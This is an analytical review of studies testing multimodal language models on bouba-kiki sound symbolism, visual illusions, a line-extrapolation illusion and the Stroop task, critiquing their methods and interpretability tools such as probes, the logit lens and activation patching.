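For the matching test, the researchers used Ćwiek and colleagues' recordings of "bouba" and "kiki", plus one round shape and one pointed shape. A model received one recording at a time and chose a shape, and each shape came first in the list half the time. The researchers wrote the prompt in 25 languages, collected 30 answers for each word in each prompt language, and analysed the ten languages with the fewest unusable answers.

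Models rated 536 recorded pseudowords from 1 to 7 for roundness and, in a separate prompt, for pointedness. The researchers combined the two ratings into one score and correlated it with people's ratings. They did the same for 90 shapes presented without sound.

| | Sounds: correlation with people | Shapes: correlation with people | "Bouba" matched to round | "Kiki" matched to pointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
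| People | 0.84 | 0.99 | 81% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.97 | 100% | 100% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 67% | 64% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.04 | 0.95 | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.47 | 0.94 | 18% | 77% |

The correlations for people measure how well two halves of the human raters agreed, after a correction for the smaller groups. All four models judged the shapes much as people do, so poor vision can't explain the failures in matching.

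Gemma4-E4B chose the first-listed shape on every trial, so its scores near 50% are not evidence for or against an association. Qwen3-Omni chose the pointed shape on 80% of trials. It chose the round shape on 18% of "bouba" trials and 23% of "kiki" trials, so its choices gave no sign of the expected link.

The researchers also count MiniCPM-o-4.5 as a failure and argue that its score was inflated because it chose the first-listed shape on 70% of trials. But each shape came first equally often, so this preference should pull the score towards 50%, unless unusable answers were unevenly distributed. The published rates imply that MiniCPM was right about 85% of the time when the correct shape came first and 45% when it came second. Correcting these figures with the formula for position bias gives about 69%, close to the human average of 72%. MiniCPM therefore seems to link these two words to the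 right shapes, although it may have learned the link from descriptions of the experiment.

The researchers conclude that the models' weakness lies in how they represent speech, but the evidence for this is less clear than the evidence that they recognize the shapes well. Rating a pseudoword for roundness already requires a link between sound and shape, so a low correlation may mean that the model recognized the word poorly or that it recognized the word but lacks the link. Asking the models to repeat each word would have separated these possibilities. Asking them to match a spoken "jagged" or "curved" to the shapes would have shown whether they could connect any spoken word to a drawing in this format. Qwen3-Omni's ratings of the sounds agreed best with people's, but it had the lowest average matching score.

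The researchers also compared the ratings with ten acoustic properties. People's judgements correlated most strongly (0.43) with spectral tilt, which describes how a sound's energy is divided between low and high frequencies. No model's ratings had a correlation above about 0.10 with any of the ten properties. Since this analysis also uses the ratings, it can't show whether a model failed to register spectral tilt or registered it without linking it to shape.

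### Would Gemini's success survive new words?

Gemini 3.5 Flash matched "bouba" and "kiki" to the shapes perfectly, but its ratings of the 536 pseudowords agreed only weakly with people's. The researchers suspect that it recognised the famous words. In another test that supports this, they played one of the two words without any shapes and asked whether it sounded round or pointed. Gemini was always right about both words in five of the ten languages analysed, but in English it always called "kiki" round. Perhaps it recognised the experiment more reliably when the two shapes were present. GPT-Audio-1.5, which accepts only sound, was always right about both words in eight languages, but its ratings of the pseudowords had a correlation of only 0.23 with people's.

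With new words, Gemini would probably score well below 100% but above chance. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.39 means that Gemini and people would agree about 63% of the time on which of two random pseudowords is rounder. They would probably agree more often on words chosen for a strong contrast.

Earlier models also had some success with new words when they did not have to match them to drawings. Zhao (2026), in *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rate 8,714 written nonwords on nine scales, including round to spiky. English readers then chose between pairs of these words that differed in one letter, such as "brev" and "brov". Across all 220 letter contrasts, 65.7% of the readers' choices matched the models' ratings. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models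 Associate Sound with Meaning?*, tested models on 2,930 new words, presented as text and as sound, and the models did well at choosing between "sharp" and "round". This is less direct evidence that the models agree with people, because the expected answers came from a formula based on people's ratings of other words.

In the closest test with newer models, by Illion and colleagues, ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.0 matched invented words to images better than people did. Gemini was also better than people at matching the pairs that other people had made, so its success didn't depend only on recognising its own style. But the images were free drawings that could differ in colour, complexity and other features, so the result doesn't show that either model linked the words to round or spiky outlines.

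*Hearing Like Humans?* has human ratings for all 536 recordings and all 90 shapes. A direct test could use these ratings to select clearly round and clearly pointed words and shapes, then ask Gemini to match them.

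## A full test worked through: 25 visual illusions at eight levels of instruction

Watanabe's study of 25 illusions, published in November 2026, combines most of the precautions described so far. It also reports results for each illusion, so readers don't have to rely on the averages.

### 300 images and eight prompts

Of the 25 illusions, 11 concern geometry, five lightness, three colour and three apparent motion in a still picture. Two make people see contours that are not in the picture, and one concerns depth. A program drew a normal, a reversed and a control version of each illusion. It drew each version four times, with different colours, sizes and positions, which gives 25 × 3 × 4 = 300 images.

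For 13 of the illusions, the question asks for a choice between two options, such as which of two lines looks longer, and the reversed image switches the expected answer. The other 12 have a yes-or-no question, such as whether some lines look parallel. Their reversed image is another form of the same illusion, with the same expected answer. The control images lack the inducers, and for 11 of the illusions, half of the control images contain a real difference of 10%.

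The table shows the eight levels for a Müller-Lyer figure with one line above the other.

| Level | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| −1, false fact | A false statement that one line is slightly longer, then "Even so, which line looks longer?" |
| 0, neutral | "Which line looks longer?" |
| 1, warning | The question about looks, with a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2, physical fact | "Which line is actually longer?" |
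| 3, illusion | The question about looks, with the information that this is an illusion |
| 4, kind | The same, with the kind of illusion ("an illusion of length") |
| 5, name | The same, with the name of the illusion |
| 6, truth | "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" |

Every prompt came in three wordings and ended with the permitted answers, here "top", "bottom" or "same". Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) off and on. When thinking was on, it was optional for the model. Haiku used it in 99% of cases and Sonnet in 31%. Each model in each setting was given every combination of image and prompt 16 times, each time in a new conversation. That makes 300 images × 8 levels of instruction × 3 wordings × 16 repeats = 115,200 answers for each model in each setting, and 460,800 in all.

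Most of these answers are repeats. For one illusion at one level, a setting produced 384 answers about the normal and reversed images, but they concern only eight pictures. Watanabe resampled combinations of picture and paraphrase to get an interval for a single illusion, so the interval is somewhat too narrow if a model tends to answer all three paraphrases the same way. For averages over illusions, Watanabe resampled the illusions.

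### What is true and how it looks

The models rarely gave the illusion answer when asked for the physical fact, but they often gave it when asked how the figure looked, even right after the prompt had stated the truth. In the table, D is the share of side answers that name the side expected from the illusion, and 0.5 means no overall direction. The last column counts the illusions for which the 95% interval showed an effect of the stimulus in the expected direction after the prompt had stated the truth.

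| Setting | Illusion answers, physical fact | Illusion answers, after the truth | D, neutral | D, after the truth | Illusions that follow the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

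(The two values of D for Sonnet without thinking are averages of the published results for single illusions.)

Telling the models that the figure was an illusion, or giving its kind or name, did not reduce the illusion answers. Among the questions about how the figure looked, only the one with a warning reduced them, and it worked best with thinking turned on.

The shares of illusion answers after the truth are less impressive than they sound, because a model could score high while ignoring the inducers. If it always named the same side in two-sided questions and always gave the illusion answer to yes-or-no questions, it would give the illusion answer in half of the cases for 13 illusions and in all cases for 12, an average of 74%. Haiku's share without thinking is slightly lower, at 71%. Only D and the comparison with control images can show whether the answers depend on the inducers.

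Haiku's average D of 0.55 is also misleading because some of the separate values are extreme. After the truth, D was 0.99 for the Shepard tables, two identical table tops that look different in shape, and 0.01 for colour contrast, in which the surroundings change how a patch of colour looks. A D of 0.01 means that Haiku almost always chose the opposite patch to the one people choose. With thinking on, its D for colour contrast was 1.00. Watanabe reads the average as a sign that the side answers did not follow the inducers, but the separate values show that the inducers did affect Haiku's answers without thinking, often in a different way from how they affect people.

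Thinking could raise D for two reasons. It may help a model compare the parts of a picture. On the control images with a real 10% difference, Haiku chose the larger side in 77% of cases without thinking and 100% with it. Thinking also lets a model name the figure and recall what people say about it. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking for some figures gave the illusion's name and its "typical" answer first. Sonnet's answers with thinking had a slightly higher D than those without (0.93 against 0.88 under the neutral question). But Sonnet chose when to think, so the two groups of answers may concern different pictures.

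Testing many figures cannot explain the count of 16 illusions, because chance would produce fewer than one. Twelve illusions showed the effect in every setting except Haiku without thinking. The vertical-horizontal and Jastrow figures did not show it in any setting. The Ponzo figure, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, showed it only for Haiku with thinking.

Sonnet's D for the Ponzo illusion was between 0.46 and 0.50, which is odd because the figure is about as famous as the Müller-Lyer. This may be because descriptions of the Ponzo illusion usually say that the upper bar looks longer. A model that repeats this would be wrong about the reversed drawing and get a D of 0.5, the same score it would get from a simple preference for one side.

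### Müller-Lyer and Kanizsa

Sonnet's answers to the Müller-Lyer figure look as human as this test allows. Whenever it named a line, with thinking on or off, it named the one that people see as longer, and it switched lines when the arrowheads were reversed. D was 1.00 both under the neutral question and after the model was told the truth. In all four settings, the answer was "same" when the lines in the control image were equal and the longer line when they weren't. Neither a preference for "top" nor a habit of always naming a line can produce these results.

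However, a model that had learned a rule about arrowheads would also reach a D of 1.00. So would a model that took "looks longer" to refer to the whole drawing, since the line that people see as longer also takes up more space when its arrowheads are included.

The Kanizsa figure consists of three discs, each with a wedge cut out. When the wedges face each other, people see a triangle even though its edges are not drawn. In the control images the wedges faced outwards, yet 90–100% of the answers in every setting reported a triangle. Without these images, a high share of "yes" answers to the illusion would have looked like human perception.

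For yes-or-no questions, Watanabe used the stimulus effect Δ, which is the share of illusion answers on the normal and reversed images minus the share on the controls. The next table gives averages over the four settings under the neutral question. Watanabe reports the control shares and Δ, and the shares for the illusion images are their sum.

| Figure | What people see | Illusion images | Control images | Δ |
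|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hering | Straight lines look bent | 72% | 0% | +0.72 |
| Ehrenstein | A bright disc where lines break off | 83% | 45% | +0.38 |
| Fraser spiral | Circles look like a spiral | 100% | 99% | +0.01 |
| Scintillating grid | Dark dots flash at the crossings | 2% | 0% | +0.02 |
| Kanizsa | A triangle between the discs | 72% | 94% | −0.22 |

The Fraser spiral and the scintillating grid both have a Δ close to 0, for opposite reasons. The models called nearly every Fraser figure a spiral, including the controls, and almost never reported dots in the grid. Δ can't exceed 1 minus the control share, which is only 0.01 for the Fraser spiral. The same limit keeps Δ low for the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, because the models said the controls were moving in 94–100% of answers. For these three figures, the test can show that the models answer from the general shape,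 but not whether the inducers would have an effect if the shape alone didn't already produce the answer.

A question that asks for a choice between two options, such as two directions of rotation, avoids this ceiling. In 92–100% of cases, the models also said that the control version of the rotating snakes turned, but Sonnet's D of 0.99 with thinking shows that its choice of direction still followed the drawing. Recognizing the figure may therefore have led the models to report motion, while the details of the drawing determined the direction.

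Answers about motion are doubtful for another reason. People see the Pinna-Brelstaff rings turn when they move their heads towards or away from the picture. A model given one still image gets no such movement, so its "yes" must come from something else, most likely what it has learned about such figures.

The models differed widely on Kanizsa, which the average doesn't show. Haiku's Δ was close to 0, while Sonnet with thinking had −0.45, so it reported a triangle in only about half of the illusion images. These images combine two forms of the illusion, and Sonnet may have accepted one and rejected the other. Its "yes" to the controls may also be understandable, since three discs mark the corners of a triangle whichever way their wedges face, and some people might answer "yes" too.

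The expected answers come from the literature on each illusion, and some of the new drawings may affect people weakly or differently. Watanabe collected no human data to check this. Watanabe mentions the reversed vertical-horizontal figure, for which even the expected direction is uncertain. The models also correctly answered "same" to only 57% of that figure's controls. The lack of an effect for this figure is therefore weak evidence about the models.

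### A false fact

At the lowest level of instruction, the prompt states that one side is slightly larger, and this is always the side opposite the one the illusion makes look larger. A model that follows the prompt should name that side. On the illusion images, the models mostly named the other side, with a D of 0.81–0.87.

The control images show how the models respond to such a statement when there is no illusion. The false side was random in these images, and Sonnet named it in 84% of its side answers. If the inducers had made no difference, Sonnet's D on the illusion images should have been about 0.16. Something about the illusion images outweighed a statement that Sonnet otherwise tended to follow.

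Haiku without thinking did the reverse, naming the side the prompt had not mentioned in 69% of its side answers on the controls, apparently because it treated "even so" as introducing a contrast. This tendency alone would raise D on the illusion images, where the unmentioned side is always the illusion side. It probably explains much of the difference from Haiku's D of 0.54 under the neutral question.

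Sonnet's result rules out plain obedience but not recall. If a model recognises the Müller-Lyer figure, a statement about the true lengths followed by "Even so, which line looks longer?" reads like a request for the textbook illusion. The control images give no such cue. In Watanabe's design, a model gives the same answer whether it contradicts the false statement or follows the inducers. Making the false statement agree with the illusion in half of the prompts would at least show how far the statement shifts the answers to the illusion images.

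### Does "even so" create the effect?

The same two words appear at level 6, after the truth is stated. Watanabe acknowledges that the wording invites the model to name a side, and experiments with people show how strongly such cues can affect answers. *Cognition does not affect perception* (Firestone and Scholl, 2016) discusses the finding that people judge a hill to be steeper when they wear a heavy backpack. This effect disappeared when the experimenters gave a cover story for the backpack, and only participants who had guessed the hypothesis showed the effect.

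The results for single illusions allow a partial check, because the neutral question does not contain "even so". In seven combinations of figure and setting, the models named a side in fewer than 10% of their answers to the neutral question. After the models were told the truth, no combination was below 10%, so for some figures the wording did produce side answers that were almost absent before. But in these seven cases the average D after the models were told the truth was only 0.60, so the extra answers favored one side only slightly.

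The Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and simultaneous-contrast figures had a D of 1.00 for Sonnet with either wording. The phrase "even so" probably inflated the shares of 71–89%, but it can't explain the high values of D. A version of level 6 that states the truth and then asks the neutral question would measure the inflation.

### Real differences with the inducers present

When Sonnet answers "same" to "Which line is actually longer?", it may have compared the lines, or it may have recognised the Müller-Lyer figure and given the known answer that they are equal. Both lead to the correct answer for a genuine illusion. Watanabe takes the results on images with 10% differences as a sign that the models can detect the property being tested, but those images had no inducers, so there was no famous figure to recognise.

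In older models this made a very large difference. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly judged 94% of unequal pairs of lines without arrowheads, but only 1% of those with them. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports newer, similar evidence from Gemini Flash models. Without tools, the models were almost perfect on unaltered illusions and well below chance on illusions altered so that the things being compared really differed.

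Wang and Wang then let the models draw on the images. To judge whether a line was straight, a model would draw a straight reference line next to it, usually in the right position. The model often still called the original line straight, even when the picture now showed it curving away from the reference.

Claude Opus 4.6 is closer to the models in Watanabe's study. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 63 images of original and altered illusions. Asked directly, it scored 62.75%, where guessing would give 50%. With edited images, special prompts and a majority vote over five answers, it scored 98.41%. Many of the edits removed the inducers or added reference lines, so the higher score shows that the model could use the differences once the figure had been changed, but not that it could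 judge them in the figure as drawn.

An earlier study included the missing condition. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) asked separately about the "actual" and the "apparent" feature of each figure. It used genuine illusions, controls and fake illusions, which keep the inducers but have a real difference that matches the appearance. For a fake illusion, both questions have the same answer, and a model that always answers "they are actually equal" gets the "actual" question wrong.

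Another useful test would be to alter the Müller-Lyer figure so that the line that should look shorter is actually slightly longer. A model that measures the lines and also has the illusion should name this line when asked which is actually longer. If the real difference is small, it should name the other line when asked which looks longer. A model that relies on the textbook fact should answer "same" when asked which is actually longer. Until someone runs this test on Sonnet 5.5, its nearly perfect answers about the physical fact are weak evidence that it judged the lengths from the picture.

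### Knowing the truth

People still see a visual illusion when they know it is one. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, points out that measuring the lines of a Müller-Lyer figure does not make them look equal. Even someone who has built an Ames room, a distorted room in which people seem to differ greatly in size, still sees a giant and a dwarf. Pylyshyn takes this as one reason to think that an early part of vision is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs and desires do not change what it computes. Knowledge can still direct attention before this stage and affect how a person identifies or judges things after it.

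Firestone and Scholl argue more broadly that there is no good evidence that knowledge or desire changes what people see. They count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report such effects, and argue that the studies share a few recurring flaws, one of which is confusing seeing with judging. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance. When other researchers repeated the experiment with two different instructions, the effect appeared in participants who reported how far away the target felt, all things considered, but not in those who reported how far away it visually appeared.

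Watanabe's contrast between "is" and "looks" resembles this method, and the illusion answers given after the truth resemble the way illusions persist in people. Watanabe points out the resemblance but accepts that, on these data, the answers could come from learned descriptions of such figures.

There are reasons to give the persistence itself little weight. Sonnet gave the illusion answer in less than 1% of cases at level 2, without any help, so it could already produce the true answer before level 6 supplied it. Persistence is remarkable in people because their experience conflicts with what they believe. The instruction to report how something looks lets them describe that experience. A model can follow the same instruction by giving the answer that usually comes after the word "looks" in texts about illusions.

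Impenetrability also means less in a system built like LLaVA, because its image encoder processes the picture without receiving the prompt, so no statement about the lines could change that stage. If Claude works in a similar way, a distortion in its encoder would remain after it was told the truth about the lines. But a learned description in the language model would remain too, and the answers alone don't show which of the two produced them.

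Whether a model's answer resists correction may depend on what the question asks. In the little-known illusion that Watanabe and colleagues tested, the correct answer was dot 1, and telling Qwen2.5-VL-32B this moved its average reply from dot 5.45 to dot 1.35. The prompt asked which dot a line would hit, so the correct answer was a direct reply, as it would not be if the prompt had asked how the figure looks. The two studies used different models and figures, so this is only a likely explanation.

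Both models in the ladder study come from Anthropic, and models from different companies responded very differently to the illusions in VI-Probe. Sonnet's answers followed the stimulus for 16 illusions, but that result can't be used to predict how GPT or Gemini would answer. Watanabe has released the images, prompts and code, so other researchers can run the same ladder on other models.

The code also allows a harder test because it can change the length and angle of the arrowheads in small steps, which in people changes the size of the Müller-Lyer illusion. Popular descriptions say which line looks longer, but seldom by how much for a given arrowhead. Researchers could measure, for people and for a model, how much the line that looks shorter has to be lengthened before the two look equal. If the two measurements rose and fell together over many arrowheads, general descriptions of the illusion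 would be a much less plausible source of the model's answers.

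## Looking for the association inside the model

The answers Watanabe collected from Claude could come from a distortion in its image encoder or from descriptions its language model has learned. Outside researchers can't examine Claude's internal activity to find out, but with an open model they can record and change the vectors that each layer computes.

### Three tools

A linear probe estimates a property of the stimulus from internal activity. If h is the vector that a layer computes for a drawing, the estimate is

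w·h + b

where the researcher fits the weights w and the constant b on drawings whose property is known, then tests the formula on other drawings. A probe that tells spiky drawings from round ones shows that the vectors contain the outline in an easily readable form. It doesn't show that the model uses the outline to choose a name, because the researcher fitted the weights and the model may ignore that information. A failed probe is weak evidence too, since the information may be present in a form that a linear formula can't recover.

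Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, show how far apart "readable" and "used" can be. They wanted to make three open VLMs report the wrong colour for objects in 60 photographs. For each colour they obtained a direction in the space of image vectors, once by training a probe and once by averaging the vectors of coloured shapes. They then replaced the part of each image vector h that lay along the true colour's direction a with an equal amount of another colour's direction b:

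h′ = h − (h·a)a + (h·a)b

With directions from probes, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 named the new colour in 3.7% of 300 attempts, and InternVL2.5 did so in 61.1%. With averaged directions, the three models named it in 85–96% of attempts. A probe can use any difference that separates its training examples, even one the model doesn't rely on.

A language model's final step converts the last layer's vector into a score, or logit, for every token. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer's vector to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. For example, "bouba" might have the highest score at layer 30 and "kiki" at the last layer. But training fits the final step to the last layer, so readings from earlier layers can be distorted. The token that leads at layer 30 may also have no effect on later layers.

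Interventions change internal activity to see whether the answer changes. Researchers can set part of the activity to zero (ablation), push it in a chosen direction (steering, as Savietto and colleagues did) or copy it from one run of the model into another (activation patching). *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a typical patching procedure. The researchers run the model normally, run it again with enough noise in the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, and then repeat the noisy run with one component restored to its normal value. If Δ is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, the component's share of the effect is

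(Δ restored − Δ noisy) / (Δ normal − Δ noisy)

If Δ is 2.0 normally, 0 with noise and 1.5 after the researcher restores one layer, that layer accounts for 75% of the effect.

Patching can also compare answers based on the image with answers based on general knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) copies activity between a run of each kind, such as one in which the model answers that a pictured strawberry is blue and one in which it answers that strawberries are red. It measures the share of examples in which the copied activity changes the top answer. The same design would suit an altered Müller-Lyer figure.

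Patching only the last token, a common method for text models, could lead a researcher to wrongly conclude that a layer has no influence on a VLM's answer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), this method left 90–98% of answers unchanged in nine VLMs. The paper attributes this to visual information being spread over the whole sequence of tokens.

### A line that points to dot 1

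Watanabe and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of a model's internals using an illusion borrowed from psychology. Their figure shows a short line inside a circle at the lower left, rising at 23.5°, and a column of 11 dots along the right edge. If extended, the line would hit the top dot. In an online experiment, 131 people said which dot it would hit, counting once from the top and once from the bottom. Only six correctly answered "1" when counting from the top. The researchers attribute this to people seeing lines close to horizontal as flatter than they are.

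Five VLMs answered the same two questions 60 times each, in separate conversations. The researchers combined the answers into an index that is 0 for correct answers and 10 for the largest possible error:

index = [(dot from the top − 1) + (11 − dot from the bottom)] / 2

| | Average from the top | Average from the bottom | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
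| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

All five models erred in the same direction as people, but the correct dot was at the very top, so any error had to go in that direction.

The index also has a neutral value that the researchers don't discuss. A model that answers both questions with the same number n, regardless of the line, gets [(n − 1) + (11 − n)] / 2 = 5. The two Qwen models and Claude Sonnet are within about one standard error of 5, which is what one would expect if they habitually named a number around 4 or 5. People's index is about four standard errors below 5, so their answers depended on which end they counted from. Gemini and GPT-5.5 pointed below the middle of the column, which is better evidence of a shared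 bias, but the researchers tested only one angle, so they can't show that either model's answer would move if the line did.

In a qualitative demonstration, the researchers asked ChatGPT to add a star to the dot the line would hit. The star appeared near dot 6, the middle of the column, so this single picture also can't show whether ChatGPT extended the line in a biased way or just preferred the middle.

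The models are unlikely to be recalling this particular figure. None of the four models in the recognition check could name it. For Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, this is useful evidence against recall, because they named the classical figures in 65–100% of attempts. It is little evidence for Qwen, which named the Müller-Lyer and Poggendorff figures in only 10% of attempts and never named the Kanizsa figure. Better evidence that Qwen isn't recalling the figure is that the picture is obscure and the one paper known to discuss it as an illusion appeared after the model's release.

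### What the probes recovered

Watanabe and colleagues examined the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They drew 68 new images, four versions of each of 17 angles, and trained probes on the image encoder's output. The probes recovered the angle with an average error of 2.2°, or 2.4° after the layer that connects the encoder to the language model. Probes for the dot number were off by 0.6 to 0.7 dots, whereas the model's answers were off by 4.2 dots from the top and 5.6 from the bottom. The researchers conclude that the encoder's output is accurate and that the bias arises later.

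There is good evidence that information about the angle reaches the language model, though the published errors are probably too small. The researchers tested each image with a probe trained on the other 67, which included three other versions of the same angle. Leaving out all four versions at once would be a stricter test.

The result for the dot number is less informative. Each angle in these images goes with a particular dot, so a probe can learn during training to convert the angle to a dot, whereas the model has to extend the line itself. An accurate probe therefore shows that the model had the angle it needed to work out the right dot, but not that it did so. The comparison would also be fairer if the model had answered the question for all 68 images instead of for one figure.

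### Is a correct answer overwritten?

The study's boldest claim is based on the logit lens. The researchers supplied the beginning of the model's answer, then used the lens to read the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 in each of the language model's 64 layers.

| Beginning of the answer | Middle layers (about 35–45) | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "The line would hit the" | "1" leads | "5" leads with 29%; "1" has 4% |
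| "The line would hit dot number" | "1" leads | "4" and "5" have 19% each; "1" has 9% |
| "The topmost dot is the" | "1" leads | "1" has 94% |
| "The number five is the" | "5" leads | "5" has 86% |

Watanabe and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model forms a correct answer in its middle layers and then replaces it with a human-like one, but only when it has to make a visual judgement.

But "1", the correct answer for this figure, is also the digit one would expect if the model had not yet used the line at all. It is the most common number at the start of a list or a count, and because Qwen writes numbers digit by digit, "1" can also begin "10" or "11".

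The comparison prompts don't separate a real association from an answer produced by the prompt. Anyone can complete "The topmost dot is the" with "1" without seeing the picture, so the 94% in the last layer isn't evidence about the line. After "The number five is the", "1" no longer leads, but the number five in that prompt could easily displace a default answer. The ten trials for each beginning add little, since the same picture and words should produce the same probabilities. The lens also doesn't count answers in words, such as "topmost" or "fifth".

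A figure whose correct dot lies near the middle of the column would settle much of this. If the line points to dot 7, for example, a lead for "7" in the middle layers would mean that the model has worked out the right dot, while a lead for "1" would mean that "1" was a default. In the last layer, an answer that stays near 5 would indicate a habit of naming a middling number, while an answer of 8 or 9 would match the human tendency to see the line as too flat. Dot 6 would be a worse choice because it has the same number counted from either end and is close to the model's usual answer. Watanabe and colleagues recommend a mid-column figure for future experiments, and the images they drew for the probes already vary the angle, so the lens could be run on those first. A version without the line would be a useful control.

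Even if "7" appeared and then gave way to another digit, showing that late layers overwrite it would require an intervention. A researcher could copy the middle-layer activity from a run with the line at dot 7 into a run with the line at dot 1. If the early candidate affects the final answer, that answer should move towards the one the model gives for dot 7. The copy should include the image tokens, because otherwise later layers could still read the line at dot 1. The study changed no internal activity, so overwriting remains a plausible but unproven reading of the curves.

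### Prompts that did not correct the answer

Watanabe and colleagues also tried to correct Qwen's answer by changing the prompt, and ran 20 trials of each version. The average answer was dot 5.45 with the original prompt. It stayed between 5.10 and 5.55 when they named the illusion, told the model to ignore prior knowledge, asked it to describe the slope first or mentioned an irrelevant afternoon in a library. A hint that such lines typically hit a dot near the top lowered the average to 4.20, and only giving the model the answer brought it close to 1.

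A larger test used 390 short introductions to tell the model, for example, that it was a poet or a savanna hunter, that it lived without gravity, or that it was drinking coffee on a Sunday. None of the averages came closer to dot 1. Introductions in the system prompt raised the average from 5.52 to between 6.20 and 6.40. The neutral ones raised it most, so placement mattered more than content.

The researchers compare this resistance to the way people keep seeing an illusion after learning the truth. But the two additions that clearly moved the answer towards dot 1 were also the only ones that included information about where the line goes. A model that gives a middling number without ever extending the line would respond the same way.

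### Attention to the sounds of words

The largest analysis of sound symbolism inside models is by Jeong and colleagues, who used text and recordings but no images. They tested models on 8,052 words that imitate sounds or sensations, from English, French, Japanese and Korean, and on 2,930 invented words, each made of two consonants and two vowels. The models chose between opposites such as "sharp" and "round" on up to 25 scales.

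The researchers then looked at attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the vectors of other tokens. For each speech sound in a word, they compared its attention link with the two options:

attention share of "sharp" = attention with "sharp" / (attention with "sharp" + attention with "round")

A share of 0.5 means no difference. The shares are averages over both orders of the options and include only trials in which the model gave the expected answer.

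For new words, the average share of the expected option was 0.523 in phonetic spelling and about 0.51 in recordings. For the real words, it was 0.507 in phonetic spelling and 0.501 in recordings. Jeong and colleagues report that the share rises towards the late layers, but the rise is slight. For new words in phonetic spelling, the average goes from 0.521 in the first 14 layers to 0.524 in the last 14.

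Single sounds show a clearer pattern. For new words in phonetic spelling, the share for "sharp" was about 0.54 for each of p, t and k, and 0.47 to 0.49 for m, n and l. The b of "bouba" was neutral, at 0.50. These differences are in the direction expected from the human experiments.

Some options received more attention than their opposites for every sound. In the new words, "mellow" had a share of 0.65 to 0.74 against "harsh", and "fantastical" had 0.60 to 0.71 against "realistic". One possible reason is that the method adds up attention over all of an option's tokens, which favours words that split into several. Such imbalances can raise the average without any sound symbolism. For example, "nonsolid" had a larger share than "solid" for every sound and was the expected answer for 788 of the 893 new words on that scale.

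Comparing k with m on the same scale removes this preference, but the selection of trials remains a problem. Words with k usually count as sharp and words with m as round, so the analysis mostly kept trials in which the model answered "sharp" for k and "round" for m. If attention is higher for whichever option the model is going to choose, the same pattern would appear for any sound in those words. Including the trials with unexpected answers would test this.

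Attention, like the Grad-CAM heat maps for CLIP, indicates where a model draws information from, but not what the information is or whether the answer depends on it. A direct test would be to block the link between k and "sharp" and check whether the answer changes. Spelling also matters. On the scale from sharp to round, this model scored 73% on new words in phonetic spelling but only 54% on new words in ordinary letters, which most bouba-kiki prompts use. These scores are averages over the two answers that weight precision and completeness equally.

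### Interventions on the Stroop task

Researchers have intervened on models doing the Stroop task, another experiment borrowed from psychology. In the human version, people see a colour word printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. They are slower and make more errors than when the word and the ink colour match.

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, put two colour words in one image and asked 13 open models to name both ink colours. People do better on a conflicting word if the word before it was also conflicting. Likewise, 12 of the 13 models gave the correct second colour a higher probability after a conflicting first word. Hu then used a tool that splits a layer's activity into separate features, and found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 of InternVL 3.5 4B that was more active after a conflicting first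 word.

Setting these features to zero raised errors on a conflicting second word from 17.5% to 59.2% after a matching first word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after a conflicting one. Errors on matching words hardly changed. The features therefore contribute to the correct answers, which neither a probe nor the logit lens could have shown.

It is less certain that these features deal specifically with conflict. A model that has lost some general ability can still name the ink of a matching word by reading the word, so correct answers on matching words don't rule out general damage. The features were active in many unrelated contexts, and after the change the model sometimes wrote "ink" in place of a colour. Hu doesn't report what happens when the same number of other, equally active features are set to zero, a comparison that would show how much of the effect is specific to this group.

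*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied steering to CLIP. On 90 images of colour words printed in a different colour, CLIP picked the right caption for the word 97.8% of the time and for the ink 20.0% of the time. When scrambled pseudowords replaced the colour words, about 78% of its choices matched the ink, so the meaning of the words had caused most of the errors.

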